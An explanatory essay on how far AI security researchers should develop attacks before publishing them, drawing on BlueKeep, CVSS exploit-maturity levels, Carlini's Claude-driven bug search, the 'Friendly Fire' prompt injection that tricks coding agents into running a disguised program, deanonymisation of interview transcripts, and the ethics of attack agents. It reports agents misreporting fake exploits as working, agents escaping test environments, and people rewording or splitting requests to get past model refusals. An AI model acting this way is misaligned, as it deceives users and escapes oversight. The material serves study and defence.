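# Proof-of-concept and weaponised attacks in AI security research

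## What counts as a proof of concept, a weaponised exploit and an attack agent

AI security researchers study how attackers can subvert AI systems or use them to attack other targets. They usually support a claim by carrying out the attack themselves, on a system they own or have permission to test, and publishing an account of it. This work is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both defence and attack. A demonstration that persuades a company to fix its product can also save a criminal from having to devise the attack. Researchers therefore disagree about how far to develop an attack before publishing it. Researchers in conventional software security have had the same disagreement for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from their field, so an ordinary software flaw is the easiest place to start.

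### One flaw, from bug report to attack

In May 2019 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Remote Desktop Services, the part of Windows that lets a person operate a computer remotely. The flaw, soon known as BlueKeep, let an attacker run programs on an unpatched machine over the network without logging in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had found it. A bug report of this kind lets the software's owner write a patch, which users can then install. Microsoft warned that a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, could use BlueKeep to spread as the WannaCry ransomware had in 2017. It took the rare step of patching versions of Windows that it no longer supported, according to TechTarget's *'BlueKeep' Windows Remote Desktop flaw gets PoC exploits* (2019).

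A patch also helps outsiders find the flaw, since anyone can compare the repaired program with the old one. Early public code included two partial exploits (code that makes use of a flaw) that triggered the flaw but did no damage, according to a report from the SANS Institute, a security training body, relayed by SecurityWeek. By 19 May, five days after the patch, McAfee and the exploit broker Zerodium could crash a machine, and a Kaspersky researcher followed a day later. A crash proves to defenders that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but it only lets an attacker disable a computer until it restarts. In *Analysis of CVE-2019-0708 (BlueKeep)*, MalwareTech (2019) explained that he had held back his technical write-up until other people's crash code was public.

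Getting from a crash to control takes much more skill. The attacker has to make the program fail in a way that makes it run the attacker's instructions instead of stopping. McAfee had managed this by 21 May and described the result without releasing the code, saying that release would "not be responsible". In July, the security company Sophos released a video of its own exploit, also without the code. Brandt, in *BlueKeep PoC demonstrates risk of Remote Desktop exploit*, reports that the exploit gave full control of a test machine, and that Sophos withheld the code because anyone who weaponised it could use it against every vulnerable computer. Sophos used the exploit internally to help its teams build protection, and aimed the video at people who were putting off the patch.

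An exploit at this stage works for its author on a machine the author has prepared, and it takes further work to make it usable by other people on machines they have not prepared. On 6 September the company Rapid7 published a BlueKeep module for Metasploit, the free toolkit it maintains for penetration testers (people whom organisations hire to break into their systems). Rapid7's *Initial Metasploit Exploit Module for BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708)* (2019) makes clear that the module was unfinished. It covered the 64-bit versions of two Windows releases, the user had to enter details of the target by hand, and a wrong entry crashed the machine. Rapid7 asked volunteers to add automatic targeting, improve reliability and widen the range of targets. These improvements, which both penetration testers and criminals want, are most of what "weaponising" means.

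Criminals did use the module. Microsoft's *The new CVE-2019-0708 RDP exploit attacks explained* (2019) reports that Remote Desktop crashes rose from 10 to 100 a day, starting on the day the module was released, and that the unstable module was probably the cause. By November, Microsoft's researchers had confirmed that attackers were using it to install coin miners, which use a victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. The attackers supplied the miner and the means of keeping it running, and used the exploit in a campaign that was already under way. Microsoft caught the attacks with a detection it had written for the module in early September.

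In the narrow sense, a proof of concept is the minimum needed to show that an attack is possible, such as a crash, a video, or one success on a test system. A weaponised exploit is an attack made reliable enough to use on real targets, often with components for hiding, persisting or spreading. Practitioners use the terms more loosely. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, an interview study of 16 exploit developers by Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, uses "proof of concept" for everything from a crash to a fully weaponised exploit. The narrow sense is more useful for debating how far researchers should develop an attack.

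### The exploit-maturity scale

The closest thing to an official scale is a measure in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which organisations use to rate how serious a flaw is. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports incident-response teams, owns CVSS, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page. The levels below condense the wording of *Exploit Maturity* by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

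| Version 3, "Exploit Code Maturity" | Version 4, "Exploit Maturity" |
|---|---|
| **Unproven**: no exploit code is available, or the exploit is theoretical | **Unreported**: no known public proof of concept, no known attempts, no known tools that simplify an attack |
| **Proof-of-Concept**: code exists but does not work in all situations and may need substantial changes by a skilled attacker, or a demonstration is impractical against most systems | **Proof-of-Concept**: code is public, with no known attempts and no known tools that simplify an attack |
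| **Functional**: the code works in most situations where the flaw exists | **Attacked**: there are reports of attacks, successful or not, or tools that simplify an attack exist, publicly or privately |
| **High**: the code works every time, or a worm or similar program is delivering it, or an attacker needs no code and the details are widely available | (no fourth level) |

Both versions also have a "Not Defined" value. According to the version 4 text reproduced in docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, a flaw with that value counts as Attacked because the worst case is assumed.

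Version 3 grades the exploit code, so BlueKeep's crash code belongs at Proof-of-Concept, and the September module sits somewhere between that and Functional because the user had to fill in so much. Version 4 grades the threat instead, and a toolkit is enough for a flaw to be rated Attacked. By that wording, BlueKeep would have reached Attacked no later than the day of the Metasploit release, weeks before anyone confirmed a break-in. According to the security company Red Canary, the measure was changed because the older one mixed up whether an exploit was available, whether anyone had reported it, and features of the target's surroundings. The change makes sense for defenders deciding what to patch first, but it is less useful to a researcher deciding when to stop, since a rough script and a polished one can share a level in version 4 until there is an attack or a toolkit. Neither version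 records how much work the exploit took. Both also rate one flaw at a time, which becomes a problem when rating an agent.

### Two ways of disclosing a flaw

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix a flaw, and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, use the older name "responsible disclosure" and note that software vendors and emergency response teams prefer it. Decipher's *No public BlueKeep exploit yet but clock is ticking* argued in 2019 that attackers go after flaws that have public exploit code, so holding the details back ought to delay them while more people patch. This works only if the flaw is patchable, meaning that its owner can end its exploitation by fixing it, and even then patching is slow. Nearly four months after Microsoft's BlueKeep patch, Rapid7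 cited scans that still found just over a million vulnerable systems exposed to the internet. A finder can also choose redacted publication, which gives the result and the evidence for it but withholds the code or details an attacker would need. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used both methods for flaws that its Mythos Preview model found. It described several that the software's maintainers had already patched, and for many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details that doesn't reveal them but will later let anyone check that Anthropic had them.

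Full disclosure means publishing a flaw and its technical details, with or without notice to those who can fix it. Its supporters want to force owners to act and to give defenders whatever attackers have. Rapid7 made the second argument when it released the BlueKeep module, writing that access to attackers' capabilities is critical for defenders, especially those who depend on open-source tools. A flaw can go through coordinated disclosure first and full disclosure later. With BlueKeep, users had a patch for 115 days before Rapid7 published the exploit code.

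### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

The phrase "AI attack" covers two kinds of research. In attacks on AI systems, the target is the model or the product built around it. Data poisoning plants misleading examples in the data a model learns from, so that the model later misbehaves. Model stealing copies a model's parameters or abilities without permission, for instance by collecting its answers to many questions. Prompt injection hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. In attacks carried out with AI, the attacker uses a model as a tool against someone's network, software or staff. An attack can be of both kinds, as in Happe and colleagues' example of a website whose hidden text makes a visiting agent attack a different website.

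The distinction affects whom a researcher can warn. Someone who finds a prompt injection in a commercial product can report it to the company, though the company may not have a complete fix. Someone who shows that a model writes persuasive fraudulent emails can tell the model's developer, but can't warn the people who will receive the emails because they can't be identified in advance. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it outside the developer's control, the developer can't withdraw the copies already in circulation.

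Many published attacks that use AI are low-effort demonstrations, made with off-the-shelf models, a short prompt and little or no engineering. An attack agent is more substantial. It combines a language model with software, called a scaffold or harness, that gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure so that it can plan and carry out attack steps with little human help. The model proposes a step, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next. The scaffold is usually ordinary, predictable code. Happe and colleagues point out that users can often replace the model after the tool's release, so an agent that was weak when published may become much stronger without its author changing the code.

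An exploit targets one flaw, so the BlueKeep module cannot take over a computer that has the May 2019 patch. An agent starts from a goal and a set of tools and looks for whatever weakness the target has, which is why Happe and colleagues compare building one to teaching students penetration testing. Coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher with an exploit reports the flaw to the software's owner and waits for the patch, was not designed for such general methods, because an agent's developer has no particular flaw to report. Happe and colleagues make this difficulty part of a wider argument about how unpredictable agents are.

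Evaluators nevertheless grade agents on much the same stages that BlueKeep went through. *ExploitBench* (2026) is typical, with stages that run from triggering a faulty line of code, through a crash and partial control of memory, to running any code the attacker likes. *ExploitGym* (2026) gives the agent an input that already triggers the bug and tests whether it can get from there to unauthorised code execution. Many agents stop at the crash. *CyberBinGym* (2026) looks closely at 22 tasks on which at least one of three agents achieved a real exploit. Codex succeeded on 20 of them, Claude on 6 and Kimi on none, while Claude got no further than a crash on 13 and Kimi on 17. These are not overall success rates, because the 22 tasks include only those that at least one agent exploited.

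How far an attack gets also depends on the model. Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source software and graded the worst crash on five tiers. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the third tier once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier, full control, on ten separate targets. In another test, which used 41 environments with known flaws, Anthropic found that every model could reach or trigger the flaws, but only models since Opus 4.6 made any progress towards control. These are Anthropic's figures for its own models. Crashing a program and writing an exploit for it are different results, and a report that treats them as the same will overstate or understate what the model did.

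### Three meanings of effort

People on all sides of this debate appeal to how much effort an attack took, but they may mean the effort of discovering it, building it or running it. These differed greatly for the Sophos exploit. Brandt calls the reverse-engineering of Microsoft's patch, from which the team learned what there was to attack, an "arduous" process. He judges that automating the finished exploit, the last step in building it, would have taken a criminal "very little effort". The exploit took about a minute to run.

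Publication reduces some of this work more than the rest. A clear explanation spares the reader the discovery, and working code also spares them most of the building. The reader still has to run the attack, which takes close to no effort or money for a software exploit but means paying for model use for an agent. Uplift is how much easier an attack becomes for someone who has the publication than for the same person without it. It therefore depends on what the reader would otherwise have had to do, and the author's own hours are only a rough guide to that. A single line of text that defeats a model's safeguards may take a second to paste but may have taken somebody months to find, so calling it low-effort describes only the pasting. On the other hand, a team could spend a year on an agent that does nothing a free model would not do when asked, and publishing it would give little away. The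 claim that a demonstration "only shows what anyone could already do" holds only if both discovery and building are easy for people other than the author.

### The question and four answers

How far, then, should a researcher develop an attack before publishing it, and how much of it should the researcher publish?

- **Publish low-effort demonstrations.** An attack that needs only an off-the-shelf model and a short prompt is safe to publish, because it warns defenders and teaches attackers nothing they could not readily do.
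- **Draw the line at purpose-built attack agents.** An agent engineered to attack is a different thing from a demonstration, because it hands its users a working capability that no single patch can remove.
- **Build strong attacks and withhold the means.** Researchers should find out how bad an attack can get, since weak tests give false comfort, and should publish the results while keeping back the code and details.
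- **Publish working attacks in full.** Defenders need the real thing in order to test and repair their systems, and secrecy mostly protects negligent owners and attackers who have the means already.

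## The case for publishing low-effort demonstrations

Step by step, the argument for publishing low-effort demonstrations runs like this:

1. The attack needs only a short prompt and a model that anyone can use.
2. Anyone who wants to carry it out can therefore do so already, with little effort.
3. Publication therefore adds little uplift.
4. Publication also warns defenders, some of whom did not know about the attack and can act on the warning.
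5. Publication therefore does more good than harm.

Li (2026) defends publication in almost exactly this way in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, a paper on identifying people in anonymised interviews. Li judges the marginal risk of publication to be limited because the tools are widely accessible and the attack takes no special infrastructure or advanced skill. Motivated attackers could plausibly find it themselves, and some may be using it already. Li weighs that risk against the benefit to other researchers, who can measure the threat and work on defences.

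The weak point is the move from step 1 to step 2, and a little arithmetic shows why. Uplift can be written as a difference in effort (*E*), without the publication and with it:

*U* = *E*(without) − *E*(with)

Each *E* is the total effort of discovering, building and running the attack. Running it takes about the same effort with or without the paper, so that part cancels out in the subtraction. A low *E*(without) guarantees low uplift, since a paper can't save its readers more work than they would otherwise have to do.

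The figures in this example are invented. They compare an obvious attack with an ingenious one, in hours of a criminal's work.

| Invented example | Discovering | Building | Running | Total | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious attack, no paper | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | |
| Obvious attack, full paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ingenious attack, no paper | 300 | 2 | 1 | 303 | |
| Ingenious attack, full paper | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 300 |
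| Ingenious attack, redacted paper | 100 | 2 | 1 | 103 | 200 |

The full papers on the obvious attack and the ingenious one could both truthfully state that the attack takes a short prompt and an hour to run, but the second paper saves an attacker a hundred times as much work. Suppose a criminal will spend at most 40 hours on the job. This criminal could develop the obvious attack without the paper, which saves only an afternoon, but could use the ingenious attack only after somebody published it in full. A redacted version would keep the ingenious attack out of this criminal's reach, but not out of reach of someone with 150 hours to spend.

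*E*(without) is also the hardest of these quantities to observe. By the time researchers write up an attack, they know how it works, so it probably looks more obvious to them than it would to anyone else.

### Carlini's search for bugs, one file at a time

Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, gave a talk on malicious uses of language models at [un]prompted, an AI security conference, in 2026. In his abstract, reproduced in *Insights · April 1st, 2026* (2026), he wrote that models can now automate attacks "that were previously only possible by human adversaries". He expected adversaries to do harm at a larger scale and a lower cost.

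Carlini's own setup was very small. Lynch's *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) describes a short script that went through the source files of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each file, the script prompted Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, to look for a serious vulnerability. Going file by file kept the model from repeatedly finding the same flaw. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released less than two months before Lynch wrote.

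The search found several heap buffer overflows, errors that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory, that could be exploited over a network. "I have never found one of these in my life before," Carlini told the audience. One had been in the kernel's network file-sharing code since 2003, and exploiting it requires two machines working together against a server. Lynch reports that Carlini chose this example to show that the model was doing more than spotting common patterns, because finding the flaw required a detailed understanding of the file-sharing protocol.

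Carlini also searched Ghost, a system for publishing websites. The model found a flaw that let a stranger read a site's database, then wrote an exploit that extracted the administrator's credentials from a test copy on Carlini's machine. His email to the maintainers, included in Anthropic's record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost*, calls the exploit "entirely Claude-generated" and says he validated the bug by hand and tried to write a patch. He sent the report on 15 February 2026, and Ghost released a patch the next day. Ghost thanked "Nicholas Carlini using Claude" in its advisory for disclosing the flaw responsibly.

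Disclosure went more slowly for Linux. Lynch counted five kernel flaws that Carlini had either fixed or reported. Carlini had not reported several hundred more crashes because he had not had time to check them, and he refused to send the maintainers "potential slop".

*Nicholas Carlini*, harryf's notes on the talk, states that a bad actor needs no security expertise to do the same and can simply run the model and ask. It also reports Carlini as saying that current models are already better than he is at finding vulnerabilities. The wording is harryf's. Carlini's abstract makes a more modest claim about scale and cost, and his remark that he has never found such a bug himself supports only the comparison with his own abilities.

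The low-effort argument applies to Carlini's method but not to the flaws he found with it. He described the method openly, and it can be stated in one sentence. Each flaw, however, took a long automated search to find and an expert to check, and disclosing one before it was patched would have saved an attacker both steps. Carlini reported the Ghost flaw to Ghost's maintainers before he spoke about it.

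That did not prevent harm. ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026) cites a finding by the security firm Qianxin XLab that attackers had used the flaw against more than 700 web domains, including those of universities and technology companies. ThaiCERT's notice is dated 26 May, more than three months after the patch. Anthropic published its full record on 3 June, so the record can't have started the campaign. The attackers could have worked from the patch, which is public because Ghost is open-source, or from the advisory or the talk, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. A criminal who had run the search before Carlini would have found the flaw before a patch existed.

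### Friendly Fire

Carlini used a coding agent to find flaws in other software. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, attacked the agents that do this work. They published their proof of concept, "Friendly Fire", on 8 July 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*.

AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code and OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, when used as security reviewers. Milanov and Khlaaf added misleading text and a disguised program to a copy of an ordinary open-source library. When a user asked the agent to test the library's security, the text led the agent to treat the program as part of the job and run it on the user's computer. This prompt injection is serious because an attacker who can run a program on a machine can then steal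 from it or damage it.

Both agents had their standard configuration, with no added plug-ins. However, the attack depends on the agent being in an autonomous mode, where it approves its own commands (The Hacker News, 2026). The companies offer this mode for long tasks, with a classifier meant to stop dangerous commands, so people who review a lot of code have good reason to use it.

Milanov and Khlaaf designed the attack for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs the newer Claude models noticed something odd, such as a mismatch between the program and its supposed source code, but ran the program anyway. The brief describes repeated successes but gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible on these products but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

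They limited what they released. Their public repository has the files and instructions needed to reproduce the attack, but with a harmless program in place of the malicious one. They offer the malicious program to AI laboratories and researchers on request. They left out anything that would help automate the attack or adapt it to other systems, and they didn't try to go further into the machine after gaining a first foothold. They also put off work on making the attack harder to notice, to get the warning out quickly.

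Milanov and Khlaaf contacted both companies even though Friendly Fire fell outside the scope of their disclosure policies. They believe nobody can fix the weakness in the model itself, because language models don't reliably separate data from instructions. If they're right, no patch is coming, and users are the people who most need the warning. The brief recommends keeping agents that can run arbitrary code away from untrusted material. In its shorter summary for policymakers, AI Now Institute goes further and recommends against using agents in cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure. The demonstration is good evidence for the narrower advice, but the broader recommendation depends on the weakness being permanent, which a few successful attacks on current products can't establish.

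### Identifying anonymous interviewees

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. An AI tool, Anthropic Interviewer, had conducted the interviews, and the company had removed some identifying details from the transcripts. Each of the 125 scientists interviewed had described a recent research project, and Li asked whether an ordinary model with web search could identify it.

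A model picked out the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for publications matching each one and rated its confidence in every candidate. It gave its highest rating in seven cases, and Li checked these by hand and accepted six. The seventh project was probably still under review, although the search had found earlier papers by mostly the same authors. The six matches make up a quarter of the transcripts that Li tried to match and about 5% of all the scientists' interviews. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows down who the interviewee could be, but some of the matches were to theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee.

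Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Li reports similar success with a version that used consumer chat services and needed no programming. The stakes for the interviewees are personal, because some had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their own technical skills, and some had described uses of AI that their employers or journals might not allow.

Li wrote to Anthropic within a day of the dataset's release and suggested taking it down, at least temporarily, and asking the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had done nothing more by 8 January 2026. Step 4 of the argument is therefore much weaker here than it was for Ghost, because the one organisation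 that could have reduced the exposure did not think there was a problem to fix, and the interviewees could not take back what they had said. The benefit goes mostly to people who might take part in future studies and to researchers deciding whether to release their own transcripts.

*AgentDoxx* (2026) later examined all 1,250 transcripts from the same data and initially matched 61 of them to named individuals. It then repeated the searches, because separate runs can identify different people for the same transcript. Li had predicted that the risk would grow as interviewees published more of their work and as models improved.

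### Cheap to run, hard to think of

Li's four minutes and 50 cents cover only running the attack. One way to judge how long an attacker would have taken to think of it is to look for other people who independently had the same idea.

Carlini's bug search had plenty of precedents. Checkmarx's *Learning About LLM-Based Zero-Day Hunting with Claude Code’s Opus 4.6* lists earlier cases, including a previously unknown flaw in the database software SQLite that Google's Big Sleep project found with a language model in 2024. Forty-two teams had competed in a US government contest to build systems that find and repair flaws automatically. In January 2026, before Carlini's talk, a computer scientist with little hacking experience spent a weekend pointing Claude at programs and asking for vulnerabilities. Since so many people had already had the idea, criminals did not need a conference talk to discover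 it.

Friendly Fire's repository, by contrast, saves attackers work. The brief mentions a cruder attack from a few weeks earlier, in which the maintainer of a Java testing tool planted a plain instruction telling AI agents to delete code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not. Friendly Fire got past Claude Code because Milanov and Khlaaf had observed which checks the agent makes before it runs an unfamiliar program, and had prepared their files to pass them. Anyone who copies the repository gets those prepared files. Replacing the malicious program with a harmless one removes little of this help, since a criminal who wants to use the attack probably already has a malicious program but lacks the disguise. Milanov and Khlaaf note that an attacker could find a disguise with little effort, by trial and error against the model. That is plausible, but copying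 the repository would still save the attacker that effort.

Li's attack falls between these two. People have long matched anonymous records to public information, and Li cites a well-known example from 2006 that used Netflix film ratings. The models removed the need for labour and expertise. But they also have safeguards against identifying people, which Li got round by dividing the task into steps that looked harmless. Li mentions this in the paper and withholds the prompts and the detailed procedure.

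The decision to withhold the prompts is hard to reconcile with the claim that publication adds almost nothing. If attackers could readily do all of this already, withholding the prompts would protect nobody. Milanov and Khlaaf also withheld something, as did Carlini with his unreported crashes, though partly because he had not checked them. All three were more cautious than the argument supports, since they published the result and the general method but kept back at least some of the parts that would have taken an attacker time.

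### Easy for an expert

Carlini had worked in security for years before he wrote his short script, so how easy he found it is poor evidence of what a beginner could do. Other people have made a few attempts to get results from a simple prompt.

*Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?* describes a weekend experiment in January 2026 in using Claude to find software vulnerabilities. The writer has a doctorate in computer science and has published in security venues, but claims to be "not a hacker". Claude at first refused to help on ethical grounds, and the writer reworded the request until it agreed. It then reported a series of vulnerabilities that were not real. One was a documented feature of the program. Another required the attacker to already control the settings of the victim's computer, which would leave most other programs just as exposed. When told to try harder, Claude produced a more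 sophisticated attack, tested it and declared it real, but it had misunderstood the purpose of the check it claimed to have defeated. The writer could establish this only by reading the manual and thinking about who the attacker was supposed to be.

Checkmarx, a security company, tried the same thing with the same model as Carlini, Opus 4.6, asking it to look for vulnerabilities in the whole codebase of n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. A single prompt used about 90% of the available tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and produced eight findings, of which two were real. Checkmarx concluded that good results require security expertise, including knowing how to divide a codebase into pieces that a model can review. The company sells competing tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, though it also says that models can find unknown flaws.

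Neither was a fair repeat of Carlini's search. The January experiment predated Opus 4.6, and Carlini himself found that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, both less than a year old, turned up only a small fraction of what Opus 4.6 did. The writer's failure may have had more to do with the model than with the person using it. Checkmarx had the right model but gave it everything at once, and its researchers observed that results get worse with more code. Carlini's script avoids this problem by naming one file at a time, so his talk may have given beginners a small but useful piece of know-how. However, Crosley (2026) reports in *When Your Agent Finds a Vulnerability* that Carlini's setup also included specially instrumented builds, versions of a program that make memory errors easy to see. If this second-hand account is right, a beginner who copied only the script would be missing part of the method.

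This weakens step 2 of the case for publishing, because "anyone" can't already do what Carlini did. The conclusion can still hold, though, since a beginner who fails both with and without the talk gains no uplift from it. The people who gain are those in the middle, who have enough skill to tell a real flaw from a false one but had not worked out how to direct the search. Such an attacker might also be satisfied with Checkmarx's results. Two real flaws out of eight is a poor record for a tool that a company must rely on every day, but a criminal may need only one. Better models will presumably move more people into this middle group, so an estimate of who can use a demonstration applies only to the models available when it was made.

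### When a quick demonstration is false

Low effort also makes it easier to publish an attack that does not work. In *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, to write proof-of-concept exploits for 20 known flaws in Java software. In the simplest version of the test, an exploit counted as a success if it ran without failing and printed a message that it had triggered the flaw. The researchers then checked automatically whether each apparent success had reached the vulnerable code.

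Many of the exploits that appeared to succeed had not. In the simplest version, gpt-oss-20b had the most apparent successes, 18 out of 20, but only 5 held up. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 17 to 8 and GPT-5 from 17 to 9. Some exploits printed the success message whether or not the attack worked. In others, the agent wrote an imitation of the vulnerable code and attacked that instead. Across all the tests, the automated check rejected 44% of the apparent successes, and when the researchers inspected exploits by hand, they judged 71.5% invalid.

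The higher figure needs care because the discussion section applies it to successful exploits, while the abstract describes an inspection of successful and failed ones together. In a revised version of *POC-GYM*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues report that 116 of 338 runs had looked successful, but only 65 of those reached the vulnerable code, so 44% again did not. For that version they inspected by hand only the exploits that had already failed the automated check, so 44% is the safer number to rely on. Both figures come from 20 flaws in one programming language and from models that were current in 2025. Newer agents can write real exploits, and the strongest configurations in *ExploitGym* succeeded on a meaningful share of its 898 real flaws.

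Fake exploits weaken the case for publishing, even though they give attackers nothing, because publication is supposed to warn defenders. Security teams use published exploits to write the rules that detect attacks. GreyNoise's *The PoC Pollution Problem* (2025) describes AI-written exploits that look legitimate but prove bogus when inspected, which wastes researchers' time and can lead to detections that don't work. VulnCheck's *Death by 20k PoCs* reports that the company's reviewers reject some public exploit repositories as AI-generated fakes.

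The author can remedy this by checking the result without relying on the model's output alone. Carlini did this before he wrote to Ghost, and Li read both the transcripts and the publications before accepting six matches and rejecting one. This checking is slow and takes skill, and describing the attack as "a few prompts" leaves it out. Carlini had several hundred unreported crashes that still needed to be checked.

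## The case that purpose-built attack agents cross a line

The argument for publishing low-effort demonstrations assumes that an attack takes about as much work to run with the paper as without it, so that running it drops out of the calculation of uplift. That assumption fails for attack agents, because running attacks is the work they take over. Someone with an ordinary exploit still has to find machines with the flaw, read each response, work out what went wrong and choose the next step. An agent's user leaves most of this to the software, and can do so again for every new target. The uplift from a published agent is therefore closer to

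*U* = *F* + *n* × *r*

where *F* is the one-off saving in discovering and building the attack, *n* is the number of targets, and *r* is the running effort saved on each. If an agent saved ten hours per target (an invented figure), its user would gain little against one company but 2,000 hours against 200 of them, roughly a year of full-time work. The agent need not contain any new technique for this to happen, so a researcher who asks only whether a publication reveals something new will miss most of what an agent gives away.

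The author also has little power to undo the release. No single patch can disable an agent. If the author deletes it, other people still have copies, and those copies improve whenever somebody releases a better model.

### Behaviour, impact and users

Happe and colleagues develop this view by arguing that traditional penetration-testing tools have three limits. A reviewer can list what the tool does, the operator's settings limit what it affects, and the skill it demands limits who uses it. In their account, some earlier tools lacked only one of these limits, while an attack agent lacks all three.

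| Tool | Behaviour | Impact | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, which feeds a program malformed input to find bugs | Open: nobody knows beforehand what it will find | Limited: it only produces findings | Limited: it needs infrastructure that mainly defenders have |
| Vulnerability scanner in a power plant | Limited by the agreed rules of the test | Open: fragile control systems may fail | Limited: few people have physical access |
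| Metasploit | Limited to a curated set of modules | Limited: the operator picks the target | Open: many more people can use exploits |
| Attack agent | Open: the model's choices vary from run to run | Open: it pursues a goal by whatever means it finds | Open: it demands much less skill |

An agent's model may act differently on two runs of the same task, and may invent reasons afterwards for what it did. A reviewer therefore can't fully check the agent before release, and an investigator may never establish why it attacked a particular system. Replacing the model makes the agent even harder to predict. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who builds in the best available safeguards to keep an agent within the systems its user is allowed to test. A user later connects a more capable model, which gets round the safeguards although the toolmaker's code has not changed. The researchers hesitate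 to blame the toolmaker for something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But that defence is getting weaker. Happe and Cito reported that newer models improved the success rate of their own agent, cochise, by a factor of 16 to 25, so anyone who releases an agent now should expect it to become more capable, even without knowing how.

An attack agent's impact is open-ended because its developer doesn't know which systems it will attack. For the same reason, Happe and colleagues call coordinated disclosure "practically infeasible" for an agent, which has no single vendor to notify. They insist that the developer report each flaw the agent finds during testing, but the agent can still attack other systems after those flaws are fixed. Building an agent can be dangerous even if nobody publishes it. Happe and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of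 their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems.

Penetration testers used to go through long training that included professional ethics. A beginner can now pay for a model by the token and skip learning both the skills and the ethics. Happe and colleagues also warn against relying on human approval of each step as a safeguard. It protects honest testers from accidents but doesn't stop criminals, who will approve the attack.

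They claim that the combination matters more than any one change, since limits on two dimensions can make up for a missing limit on the third. This is plausible, but the dimensions matter to different people. An agent that strays outside the agreed targets is a serious problem for an honest tester, who has a contract to respect, but not for a criminal, who has no agreed targets. For someone deciding whether to release an agent, the important questions are whether it can handle systems its author never saw and whether unskilled people can use it.

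### Recommendations short of a ban

Happe and colleagues ask researchers to prioritise defensive research, but not to stop building attack agents. Where a project serves both attack and defence, they want the attacking components put behind structured access, meaning a controlled service whose provider can monitor and restrict use. They also say that a person should supervise any agent running outside a contained test environment. In their view, authors should log what an agent does, name the exact models they tested, and try at least two, to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Authors should also publish a safety review covering which actions the scaffold blocks, which it can't prevent, and how someone might modify it. Happe and colleagues want journals and conferences to require an assessment of whether the work helps defenders more than attackers and whether its release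 can be reversed.

They come closest to drawing a line when they write that if a tool makes malicious use easier by significantly more than it helps defence, the duty to do no harm would require its author to withhold it. They also see a case for proportionate restrictions on access until defenders are better prepared or reliable technical controls exist. They are writing about a whole class of tools and don't call for any particular project to be withdrawn.

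Happe and colleagues admit that the ethical traditions they draw on disagree. Value-sensitive design, which builds moral constraints into a product from the start, favours restricted deployment, while the hacker tradition of disclosure favours open-source release. Transparency, a principle the traditions share, seems to favour publishing an agent's code so that others can audit it, but the same code shows an attacker which safeguards to remove. The traditions also disagree about blame, since some judge a toolmaker by what happened and others by what the toolmaker could have foreseen. Happe and colleagues do not try to settle these conflicts. They favour open-weight models because defenders can use and inspect them, yet recommend that developers keep models with offensive abilities closed and check who their customers are.

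Two of the three, Happe and Cito, also build the kind of agent they warn about. They created cochise, which attacks simulated company networks and, according to the paper, matches junior penetration testers. With other co-authors, they have also worked on improving the ability of small models, which people can run on their own computers, to gain administrator rights on Linux. This work doesn't refute their argument, and people who build agents are well placed to know what they can do, but it makes the position harder to state as a simple prohibition. Small local models are useful to defenders who can't send confidential data to an outside company. However, no provider can monitor these models for abuse, so structured access doesn't help once the model and scaffold are public. Happe and colleagues note that researchers often defend their prototypes as too weak for real misuse, but think recent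 models have undermined that defence.

### The comparison with the life sciences

Biologists face a similar problem, and the life sciences developed rules for "dual-use research of concern", which includes experiments that could help somebody make a weapon. A 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues on malicious use extended the idea to AI. Happe and colleagues apply it to penetration testing, where the most dangerous capabilities would need something like biosafety levels, the graded precautions under which laboratories handle dangerous organisms. Before researchers published a new capability, review boards would judge how easily it might spread. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own would stay in an isolated test environment.

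The analogy supports the case against attack agents because it means someone other than the author makes the decision. A review board can accept that the researchers are honest and their results correct, and still object to what publication would let other people do. It can also object before anything has been built.

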